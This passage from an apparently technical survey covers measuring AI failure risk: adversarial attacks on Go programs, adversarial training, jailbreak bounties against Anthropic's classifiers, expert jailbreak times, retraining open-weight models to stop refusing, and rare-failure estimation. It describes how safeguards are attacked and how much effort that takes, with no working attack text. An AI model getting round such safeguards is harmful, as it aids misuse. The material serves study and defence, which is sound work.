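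| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The three rows for the second defence show how misleading a failed attack can be. Had Tseng and colleagues trained only the new adversary, they would have seen its win rate fall to 4% at 4,096 visits, and might have concluded that the program was safe as long as it searched enough. But another adversary won 42% of games against the same program even when the program searched 16 times as much. Similarly, during the nine rounds, three of the intermediate programs looked fairly robust against the adversary trained to beat them, but the ninth adversary later beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training and that the programs were no stronger.

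Fixed attacks, by contrast, took little compute to defend against. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, and each defended program soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if somebody finds a faster way to produce the attacks. The defences also made attacks harder. However, the new rings differed from the old ones in ways people hardly notice, and each time the program failed to recognise them as the same thing.

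*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers reduced the success rate of the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the attack was fixed before the network existed. The result suggests that the hybrid network judges those positions better. It is not evidence that a new adversary would do badly against it, since the first defence had cut the old adversary's win rate to zero and still failed.

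A game's rules can also define an error, regardless of who wins. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) attacks models that continue the record of a game move by move. The attacker plays only legal moves and tries to provoke an illegal reply. The most direct strategy is to choose the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. In another, the attacker looks for positions where a probe, a small program that reads the board position from the model's internal activity, is least accurate about where the pieces are. Comparing these attacks with a baseline player who picks legal moves at random helps separate errors that need an attacker from those that any unusual game would reveal.

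Tseng and colleagues note that image classifiers and large language models, like Go programs, fail badly when an attacker chooses their inputs.

### The test set attack and Goodfellow's reply

An attacker may not need an algorithm. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. If the model errs on a share $e$ of ordinary images, this takes $1/e$ attempts on average. Every defence they surveyed had some test error, so the attack would work on all of them.

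The paper concludes that a defence can make a system less secure if it makes the model slightly worse on ordinary images, as many defences do. Suppose an undefended classifier errs on 5% of images and a defended one on 10%. An attacker who tries ordinary images until one is misclassified needs 20 attempts on average against the first and only 10 against the second. The paper argues that, unless one knows what attackers can and can't do, a model that errs on a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. It gives the example of a phone app that reports whether a picture shows a hot dog. People with presumably no expertise in machine learning fooled the app with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, and posted the results on Twitter.

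Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with this argument in a subsection of his own. He writes that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. For security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find and reliably repeatable, and whether the same input fools many models, so that an attacker can prepare it on one model and use it on another. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step from an image, changing every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. It produces one altered image per original. These images take up no volume in the space of possible inputs, but nearly all of them cause errors on most undefended models.

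One wrong answer on an unambiguous test image settles $W_U$. The disagreement is about which of two imperfect models is safer to use, and on that question Goodfellow has the better argument. An attacker with a copy of the model can test thousands of images in private, so it matters little whether they find an error after 10 attempts or 20. The number of attempts matters a great deal if a website bans people after their first failed upload, but then an attack that works the first time is the greater danger. The error rate on ordinary images is the right measure of how easily an attacker can find a mistake only if the attacker does nothing more sophisticated than try ordinary images.

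Goodfellow's approach does require somebody to estimate how often attackers will appear. Let the defence raise the error on ordinary inputs by $a$ and lower the error under attack by $b$. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers, the defence reduces total error when $pb>(1-p)a$, that is, when

$$p>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

In an example from a paper by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, a defence called adversarial logit pairing is worth using if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time, because it gains about 13 times as much accuracy under attack as it loses on ordinary inputs.

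But $b$ comes from a particular 10-step attack, and Zoran and colleagues note that adversarial logit pairing performs poorly against stronger attacks. If a better attack reduced the benefit from 13 times the cost to 4 times, the threshold would rise from 7.1% to 20%. If it removed the benefit entirely, no share of attackers would justify the defence. The ease of finding errors may be the right thing to measure, but measuring it with a weak attack gives too low a value.

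## Measuring risk by the effort an attacker needs

If security depends on how easily attackers find errors, as Goodfellow argued, researchers can measure it directly by counting the minutes or hours of work an attacker needs per failure. This measure can distinguish between two systems that both have a worst-case risk of 1, when one fails after ten minutes of work and the other only after weeks. The 90-day rule in the bird-or-bicycle contest was a crude measure of this kind that counted calendar days rather than hours of work.

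The effort an attacker needs depends on the model, who the attacker is, what tools they have, and what the judges accept as a failure.

### Failure when a model writes text

Most prompts have no single correct reply, so judges have to look at what a language model writes instead of labelling its input. Let $J(x,z)$ be 1 if all judges are confident that the text $z$, written in reply to the prompt $x$, is a failure, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case risk is then

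$$W_J(\theta)=\sup_{x}\ J(x,\,m_\theta(x)),$$

where $x$ ranges over every possible prompt. A confusing or ambiguous prompt now counts, provided that the reply is unambiguously a failure. Most language models draw their replies at random, so a prompt may also fail on some draws and not on others, which matters for forecasts from sampled queries.

This definition works only if judges agree about the outputs. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses a failure that ordinary readers can recognise. Its system continues a story by one sentence and must never introduce an injury to a person or animal. Injuries include illness, death and any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Labellers used the most natural reading of the text. They disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary stories but on 10.2% of stories that attackers had rewritten. Attackers seem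 to work close to the boundary of the definition, where judges are least reliable.

### Minutes per failure

In the system of Ziegler and colleagues, a language model trained on fan fiction proposes a sentence, and a classifier estimates the probability that it contains an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and tries again, up to 100 times. The team used the lowest threshold that barely affected the quality of the stories, which was 0.18% for the final classifier. This threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences still preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

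The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled stories. For later versions, they replaced some of these with stories that had fooled an earlier classifier. People wrote some of the replacements by hand and others with a tool that suggests edits, and others were a language model's paraphrases of the handwritten ones. Contractors then attacked the first and final versions, and the team measured how long they took per successful attack. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

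| Classifier | Minutes per failure without the tool | Minutes per failure with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the effort an attacker needed, and ordinary testing would not have revealed this. On about 100,000 fresh stories, both classifiers missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries. The whole system's estimated failure rate was 3.0 per 100,000 sentences before adversarial training and 2.2 after, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. At the rate before adversarial training, someone reading the system's output at ten seconds a sentence would need about 93 hours on average to find a failure, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes.

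However, the contractors had an advantage over someone attacking the complete system, because they attacked the classifier alone and could rewrite the new sentence as well as the story before it. The story generator might almost never produce the sentences that fooled the classifier, so an attacker who controlled only the beginning of the story would presumably need longer.

Many of the failures were borderline, such as a sentence implying that somebody had died earlier. Labellers had to decide whether each of these was an injury, because a misunderstanding with the labelling company had removed the "unsure" option from the final tests. The times in the table include such cases, so they probably understate how long the contractors would have needed to find a clear failure. One of the researchers, who used the tool but searched differently from the contractors, took about an hour to find a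 sentence in which a character unmistakably dies. This was only one success by one person, but it shows that adversarial training had not removed all blatant failures.

### Bounties for breaking Anthropic's classifiers

Later tests involved more people and much longer attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty offered by Anthropic to test a safeguard for its Claude models. The safeguard uses classifiers to screen users' messages and Claude's replies, and is meant to block dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to find a *universal* jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that got past the safeguard and made the model answer all ten forbidden questions.

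A language model graded each answer against one written by a model without safeguards, and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as high. Sharma and colleagues concede that this grader sometimes confused harmless background knowledge with usable instructions. They think many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than their scores suggest.

Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and use "over 3,000 hours" as their headline figure. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, none answered more than five. One report seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the deployed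 software and did not count it against the classifiers, although a real attacker could also exploit such a fault.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Measured attacker effort is hard to interpret without the refusal rate, like a classifier's risk without its coverage. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. On 10,000 machine-generated attacks, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but attacks written in advance are weak evidence of how well it would resist people who can adapt.

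In February 2025, Anthropic held a public demonstration in which participants tried to jailbreak its system on eight questions about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, so the number of breaks is 1, 2 or 4, depending on the definition. Anthropic's later paper, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions a bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. This presumably means the demonstration, since *Constitutional Classifiers* reports no universal jailbreak from a bounty.

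Simon Willison objected on his weblog to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that non-experts need reliable help with most steps of a complex process and can't check the answers themselves. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be equally hard or independent. In the bounty, more than 30 reports included a successful jailbreak for the easiest question, and only four did for the hardest. A partial jailbreak could be enough for someone who already knows how to do the hard steps and needs help only with the easy ones.

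Anthropic's later rounds also counted partial successes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They compared four systems:

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Reported time to discovery |
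|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours (average for the universal jailbreaks) |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (the universal jailbreak) |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours (average for all five vulnerabilities) |
| Production system, which also uses Claude's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (the only vulnerability) |

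The discovery times are hard to compare because some are for universal jailbreaks and others for lesser vulnerabilities. They also exclude the time spent by testers who found nothing. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. Dividing the total time by the number of successes, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their contractors, gives 1,736 hours, nearly 60 times as long. A finder's time also can't exceed the time that participants are willing to spend, so discovery times would look short even for a very strong safeguard.

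The number of vulnerabilities per query is a better basis for comparison. It fell from 1.9 per 100,000 queries for the first system to 0.5 for the production system, which refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At the first system's rate, the 198,000 queries made against the production system would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The production system is probably harder to break, but one success in a single round is too little evidence to be sure. Anthropic also changed the payment rules and some of the questions between rounds, and the classifiers protected different Claude models.

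Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A zero in the table therefore does not mean that nobody could find one.

### Hours of expert work

The UK government employs experts at its AI Security Institute to attack such safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of leading models since November 2023. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the institute's Xander Davies (2025), gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours, for models six months apart.

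The testers nevertheless broke every system they tried. Breaking the safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, so one figure for a whole model can be misleading. Developers protect some subjects more carefully than others, and Davies attributes the improvement to this engineering work. More capable models were not much harder to break, and differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

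Expert times and bounty hours measure different things. The institute's 7 hours is the time skilled people needed to succeed, while most of the hours in Anthropic's bounty came from people who never succeeded. A safeguard that took experts 7 hours to break is therefore not necessarily weaker than one that withstood 3,000 hours of effort from a mixed group.

### What 3,000 hours without a break rule out

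Suppose that people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, whoever is working and however long they have been trying. The chance of finding none in $t$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value at which 3,000 hours without a break would have had a chance of only 5%:

$$e^{-3000\lambda}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{3000}\approx 0.001\ \text{breaks an hour}.$$

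At this rate, the next 3,700 hours would produce 3.7 breaks on average, with a 97.5% chance of at least one. It is therefore possible that every attack in the bounty failed while one to four attacks in the demonstration succeeded, even if both had tested the same system. They probably tested different systems, since the demonstration and the updated classifiers were both about chemical weapons, so the demonstration probably used the updated classifiers rather than the prototype.

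The upper limit is a pessimistic estimate. If we start by treating every rate as equally likely, then after 3,000 hours without a break, the chance of at least one break in the next 3,700 hours is $3700/6700$, or 55%. Using the mean estimate of 4,720 hours instead of 3,000 lowers the upper limit to about 0.0006 breaks an hour, or up to 2.3 expected breaks in the next 3,700 hours.

Showing that a safeguard is much stronger than this would take a great deal of testing. To lower the limit to one break in a million hours, testers would have to work for 3 million hours without breaking the safeguard. The 183 active participants in the bounty would need about eight years of full-time work to do that.

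Under the constant-rate model, one or two successes give a very imprecise estimate of the effort an attacker needs. The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a factor of 42. If each time came from a single break, the 95% interval for the true factor would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. Several breaks of each model would narrow the interval considerably.

### Why the rate is unlikely to be constant

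The demonstration suggests that attackers succeed faster as they learn. All four breaks came in the last two of the seven days. If breaks had come at a constant rate and people had worked equally long each day, the chance of this would have been $(2/7)^4$, or 0.7%. Participants may have worked more towards the end, since Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, but about 84% of all the hours would have had to fall in the last two days for the chance to reach 50%. A simpler explanation is that people needed several days to learn how the system behaved and to work through its eight levels.

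Learning makes a long run of failures less reassuring. Suppose that the rate grows in proportion to the hours that attackers have already spent. The expected number of breaks in $t$ hours is then proportional to $t^2$. If 3,000 hours without a break still allow an expected 3 breaks in that time, the expected number in the next 3,700 is

$$3\left[\left(\frac{6700}{3000}\right)^2-1\right]\approx 12,$$

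compared with 3.7 at a constant rate. Nobody knows whether effort accumulates in this way, particularly when participants work separately, but the bounty result can't exclude it.

Attackers also differ in skill, so the number of people who try matters as well as the number of hours. If each person either can or cannot break the system in the time they are willing to give it, failures by 183 people put a 95% upper limit of about 1.6% on the share who can. Among 10,000 similar people, that would still allow about 160 successful attackers. More hours from the same 183 people would add little information if none of them had the necessary skill.

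Attackers can also share what they find, so once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker needs only the time it takes to read about it. The safeguard's effectiveness then depends on how long the first discovery takes and how quickly the developer notices and fixes the fault. If each attacker finds 0.001 jailbreaks per hour, 1,000 people who each try for one hour will find one on average, as would one person working for 1,000 hours.

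Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier to beat than a real safeguard. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found.

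Other differences favour real attackers. Sharma and colleagues note that the bounty paid participants once they obtained answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give, so participants had no incentive to find a more powerful attack. A criminal group may be willing to spend more than $15,000 worth of effort, and some attackers may have better tools. The universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in Anthropic's third system are the clearest evidence that the choice of testers can change the result. The differences may not cancel out, and no published test has measured their combined effect.

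### When the attacker can retrain the model

The hours that people spend on prompts matter much less when anyone can download the model. An attacker who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and no classifier on the developer's servers will screen the results. Retraining changes the parameters $\theta$, which the worst-case formulas hold fixed. Davies reports that even in the institute's jailbreak tests, models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

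Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then compared the retrained versions with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous capabilities (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

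In both areas, the retrained versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" level in its scheme for classifying dangerous capabilities. In biology, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could already do with other open models, but it did not add much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This design assumes that the attacker removes the safeguards, so nobody has to predict how long they will last. If a model is harmless even without them, the effort needed to jailbreak it hardly matters. The result is still only a lower bound on the worst case, because Wallace and colleagues measured what one team achieved with the methods it had in 2025, and a different team might get more out of the same weights. OpenAI's researchers are probably better at training models than most attackers, which makes the bound more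 informative. But methods improve, and a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already copied.

The comparison with other models shows how much the release added to the capabilities available in August 2025, not how much harm those capabilities could do. If every existing open model were already dangerous, a new one could pass this test and still be dangerous. Test scores are also only a rough guide to what someone could do in a laboratory or against a real computer network.

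### From hours to expected harm

For a closed model, a developer has to show that the effort needed to break its safeguards is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way of doing this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. In this one, the developer first has testers attack the safeguards to estimate how much time a malicious user would need to get past them. An "uplift model" then turns the time into a change in expected harm:

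1. The developer estimates the risk without the AI system, from the time it takes to cause harm in some particular way and the number of novices willing to spend that long.
2. It estimates the risk with the system deployed, including how much the safeguards reduce it by making misuse take longer.
3. It subtracts the first estimate from the second. The result is the risk that deployment adds, measured for example in expected deaths per year.

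An example with invented numbers shows how the measured effort enters the calculation. Suppose a certain crime takes a novice 1,000 hours without assistance, and two people a year are willing to spend that long. With an unprotected AI system it takes 400 hours, and ten people a year are willing. Safeguards raise the time to 600 hours, and six people a year are willing. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successful crimes a year is 0.1 without the system, 0.5 with the unprotected system and 0.3 with the protected one. Deployment therefore adds 0.2 crimes a year with safeguards and 0.4 without.

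Measuring risk by attacker effort replaces worst-case risk with an expected risk over a population of attackers. This is sensible for a developer deciding whether to release a product, since a worst-case risk of 1 would rule out every release. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so critics can dispute each number separately.

The number of people willing to spend a given time on a crime is probably the least reliable input. Serious attempts are rare, and people who give up leave no record of how long they would have continued. In the example, the answer depends almost entirely on the differences between two, six and ten people. A developer could easily get these counts wrong by a factor of several, even if it had measured the 200 hours carefully.

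The 200-hour figure is also uncertain. The testers who produced it may be more skilled than the novices in the model, which would make it too low. Someone more skilled than the testers may also find a jailbreak and publish it, which would reduce the additional time to almost nothing for everyone else. The added risk in the example would then rise from 0.2 back to 0.4 crimes a year until the developer fixed the fault, so the calculation needs an estimate of how often this happens and how long fixes take.

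A third objection is that extra work does not deter everyone. The two people in the example who would spend 1,000 hours without any AI system will also spend the 600 hours needed with a protected one. If the system also raises their chance of success from 5% to 20%, they alone add 0.3 expected crimes a year, more than the calculation gave for everyone combined. Safeguards that only add hours of work would not prevent this increase, and an estimate based only on hours would leave it out.

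## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Two systems that both have a worst-case risk of 1 can also differ in how often they fail when nobody is trying to make them fail. If inputs come from a stated distribution $D$, the probability of failure is

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[c(x)],$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. This is the expected risk with a two-valued loss. For a self-driving car, $D$ would describe the roads, weather and traffic that the car is going to meet. Most methods for estimating very small values of $p$ come from physics and reliability engineering, where failures are rare and tests are expensive.

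### The cost of random testing

The simplest method is to draw $n$ inputs from $D$ and count the failures. If the failure probability is $p$, all $n$ tests pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. When no test fails, the 95% upper limit on $p$ follows in the same way as the limit on jailbreaks per hour:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that thinks one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its car has to crash less than once in 100 million miles, and showing this takes about 300 million miles without a crash. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) puts the human accident rate at around 1.5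 per 100 million miles, so even showing that the car matches human drivers would take 200 million miles without an accident. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the company changes the software.

Random testing can easily miss failures that exist. After $1/p$ tests, the chance of having seen none is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. (The appendix of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* puts the chance above 50% even after $2/p$ tests, but its own formula gives $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%.)

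Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than seeing one failure. For $n$ tests with failure probability $p$, the relative standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about $100/p$ tests. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, with $10^{r+2}$ samples needed to estimate a probability of $10^{-r}$.

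### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by testing likely failures more often and then correcting for having done so. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, and gives each result a weight:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}.$$

An input that $q$ produces ten times as often as $D$ does counts a tenth as much. The estimate is right on average because the average of $w(x)\,c(x)$ under $q$ is the sum of $q(x)\cdot\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\cdot c(x)$ over all inputs. The $q(x)$ cancels, leaving the sum of $D(x)\,c(x)$, which is $p$.

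Suppose a tester knows of a hard region that holds 0.1% of ordinary inputs. The system fails on 1% of the inputs inside it and never fails elsewhere, so the overall failure rate is $0.001\times0.01$, or 1 in 100,000. Random testing needs about 10 million tests to estimate this rate with a relative error of 10%. If the tester samples only inside the region, each test has a weight of 0.001, and the relative error after $m$ tests is $\sqrt{0.99/(0.01\,m)}$. This falls to 10% at $m=9{,}900$, about a thousandth as many tests as random testing needs.

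Now suppose the tester was wrong that the region contains every failure, and half of them lie outside it. The true rate is 2 in 100,000, but tests confined to the region still give an estimate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10%. The results are the same as if the region contained every failure, so the tester can't tell from them that the estimate is half the true rate.

The cancellation of $q$ fails here because $q$ is zero outside the region, where some failures lie. Giving $q$ a small positive value there makes the estimate unbiased again, but barely helps in practice. If the tester runs 9,000 tests inside the region and 1,000 outside, the chance of hitting an outside failure is only about 1%. In 99 out of 100 repetitions of this procedure, the estimate is about half the true value. In the other one, a single failure with a weight of almost 10 raises the estimate to about 50 times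 the true value. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester usually does only one. To show that the outside adds no more than 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 outside tests without a failure, which amounts to random testing.

### Why the data give no warning

The missed failures can also be far more common than the ones the tester finds. Arief and colleagues prove this for a system whose input $X$ follows a standard normal distribution and which fails when $X$ is very high or very low. Suppose it fails above 5 and below −4, but the tester knows only about the high failures and draws inputs from a normal distribution centred on 5. After about 570 tests, the estimate is roughly $2.9\times10^{-7}$ with a standard error of 10%. The true probability is $3.2\times10^{-5}$, about 110 times higher. Each test has about a 1 in $10^{19}$ chance of landing below −4, so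 more tests will not reveal the mistake.

Testers often judge an estimate by how much the weighted results vary within the sample. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain why this check can mislead. A poor proposal may produce many failures with moderate weights but miss the region where failures are most probable under $D$ and the weights are enormous. The weighted results then vary little because the sample leaves out those failures. Choi and Glynn show that with too few samples, the estimate can settle on the probability of only part of the failure set.

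The number of tests required depends on how far the proposal is from the distribution of the failures themselves. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions it is roughly

$$n\approx\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(D_F\,\|\,q)\big).$$

Here $D_F$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs given that they cause a failure, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of $D_F(x)/q(x)$ over inputs drawn from $D_F$. In the first version of the example, with every failure inside the region, the formula gives 100 tests for the confined proposal and 100,000 for random testing, which are the average numbers of tests needed to see one failure. The formula explains why some proposals fail, but a tester can't use it to check whether a particular proposal has failed, because calculating the divergence requires knowing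 where the failures are.

Methods that automatically improve the proposal have the same problem. They usually begin with an easier version of the event, find where it happens, move the proposal there and repeat with a harder version. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test with only two input dimensions and three separate failure regions. As the threshold for failure rises, the boundary near the third region changes abruptly, so adaptive methods can easily lose that region and give a biased estimate. The test's results were checked against 100 million random samples, which is possible for a formula in two dimensions but not for a car. The problem also occurs with language models, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it under-coverage.

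Arief and colleagues try to avoid false reassurance by estimating an upper limit on the failure probability $p$ instead of $p$ itself. They train a neural network to predict which inputs cause failures and set its threshold so that the predicted failure set contains the true one. They then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the larger set. If the network predicts poorly, the upper limit is looser but still valid. The guarantee requires, roughly, that raising any coordinate of a failing input never makes it safe. This condition may hold for an input such as how hard the car in front brakes, but it does not hold for pixels.

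*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error bounds that hold for a finite number of samples, and discusses Hoeffding's inequality as one source of such bounds. The inequality requires an upper limit on the weights, which is about 10 in the example with 1,000 outside tests. After all 10,000 tests, it would show only that the failure rate is below about 12%, which is a valid bound but thousands of times higher than the true rate.

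### Learning from weaker agents

In the example, the tester already knew where the hard region was. Uesato and colleagues looked for a way to find such regions in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent (here, a program trained by trial and error) drives a car around a racing track and fails if the car touches a wall. In the other, the agent controls a humanoid body that must stay standing, and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The tester chooses the starting conditions $x$, which are the shape of the track or the initial pose. Each run is also partly random, so the same start may lead to failure on one run but not the next. Let $f_*(x)$ be the probability of failure from start $x$.

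A neural network $f$ could learn to predict $f_*$ from examples of failures, but a trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough of them. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore collected data without running new episodes by reusing those from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. These included episodes in which the training procedure added random noise to the agent's actions. The network received the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of noise, and learned to predict whether the agent would fail.

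To find a failure, the tester draws 10,000 random poses, or 1,000 tracks, and tests the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent succeeds, the tester draws a new batch.

Estimating the failure rate requires a wider choice of starts. The variance of one weighted result depends on the sum of $D(x)^2f_*(x)/q(x)$ over all starts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $D(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$. Uesato and colleagues substitute the learned $f$ for $f_*$ and use rejection sampling to draw from this proposal:

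1. Draw a start $x$ from $D$.
2. Keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent from $x$. If it fails, add $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ to a running total $S$.
4. After $T$ runs, estimate the failure rate as $\hat p=ZS/T$, where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over a large number of ordinary starts.

Only step 3 requires running the agent. Suppose the predictor assigns a 4% chance of a fall to 1% of poses (the hard ones) and a 0.01% chance to the rest (the easy ones). The tester keeps 20% of the hard poses and 1% of the easy ones, so hard poses make up 17% of the tests instead of 1%. Each fall from a hard pose then counts as about 0.06 of a failure, and each fall from an easy pose as about 1.2.

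The estimate is unbiased if the proposal gives a positive probability to every start from which the agent can fail. A predictor that never outputs exactly zero meets this condition even if its predictions are bad. But if it gives a common failure a probability near zero, the estimate will be too low in nearly every run, like the estimate from 1,000 tests outside the hard region.

The search figures below are medians over five agents. The replay method retries the starts that caused failures in training, but the driving task had almost none.

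| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, replay of old failures | – | 10,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The estimates reach this accuracy 95% of the time. For the humanoid, random search took 77 hours on average to find a failure, while the predictor took 70 minutes to train and then found one in 6 minutes. Testing the humanoid at random for 300,000 episodes, longer than its training, would still leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

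The predictor cut the testing needed to find a fall by a factor of about 3,000, but the testing needed to estimate the rate of falls by a factor of only 34. Estimation is harder because an estimate has to include every common kind of failure in the right proportion, whereas a search can stop at the first failure of any kind. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the predictor had not overlooked any important kind. This is a fair conclusion for these two tasks, but they could reach it only because they had also run the humanoid for 20 million random episodes and knew the right answer. A tester who can't run that many episodes can't check an estimate this way.

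The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to how the final agent fails. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that is the product of two factors, one for how difficult the start is and one for how weak the agent is. In that case, the failures of weak agents show which starts are difficult, and the second factor doesn't matter because it scales every prediction equally. Real agents fit this only approximately. One of the five humanoids never fell when old failures were replayed, because it had learned to cope with those poses but not with all others. The assumption would fail more seriously if an agent learned a new skill late in training and with it a new way of failing, because no earlier version would have failed that way.

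Uesato and colleagues mention three protections. A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate risk, so the tester samples too widely rather than too narrowly. The humanoid's predictor also gives higher probabilities of failure to poses unlike any it has seen. The tester can also run random tests in parallel and use their result if they produce several failures. This at worst doubles the number of tests, but it doesn't help when failures are too rare for random tests to find.

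The estimates also helped the researchers choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers chose a version that was more than three times as reliable. Later versions were not always safer, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

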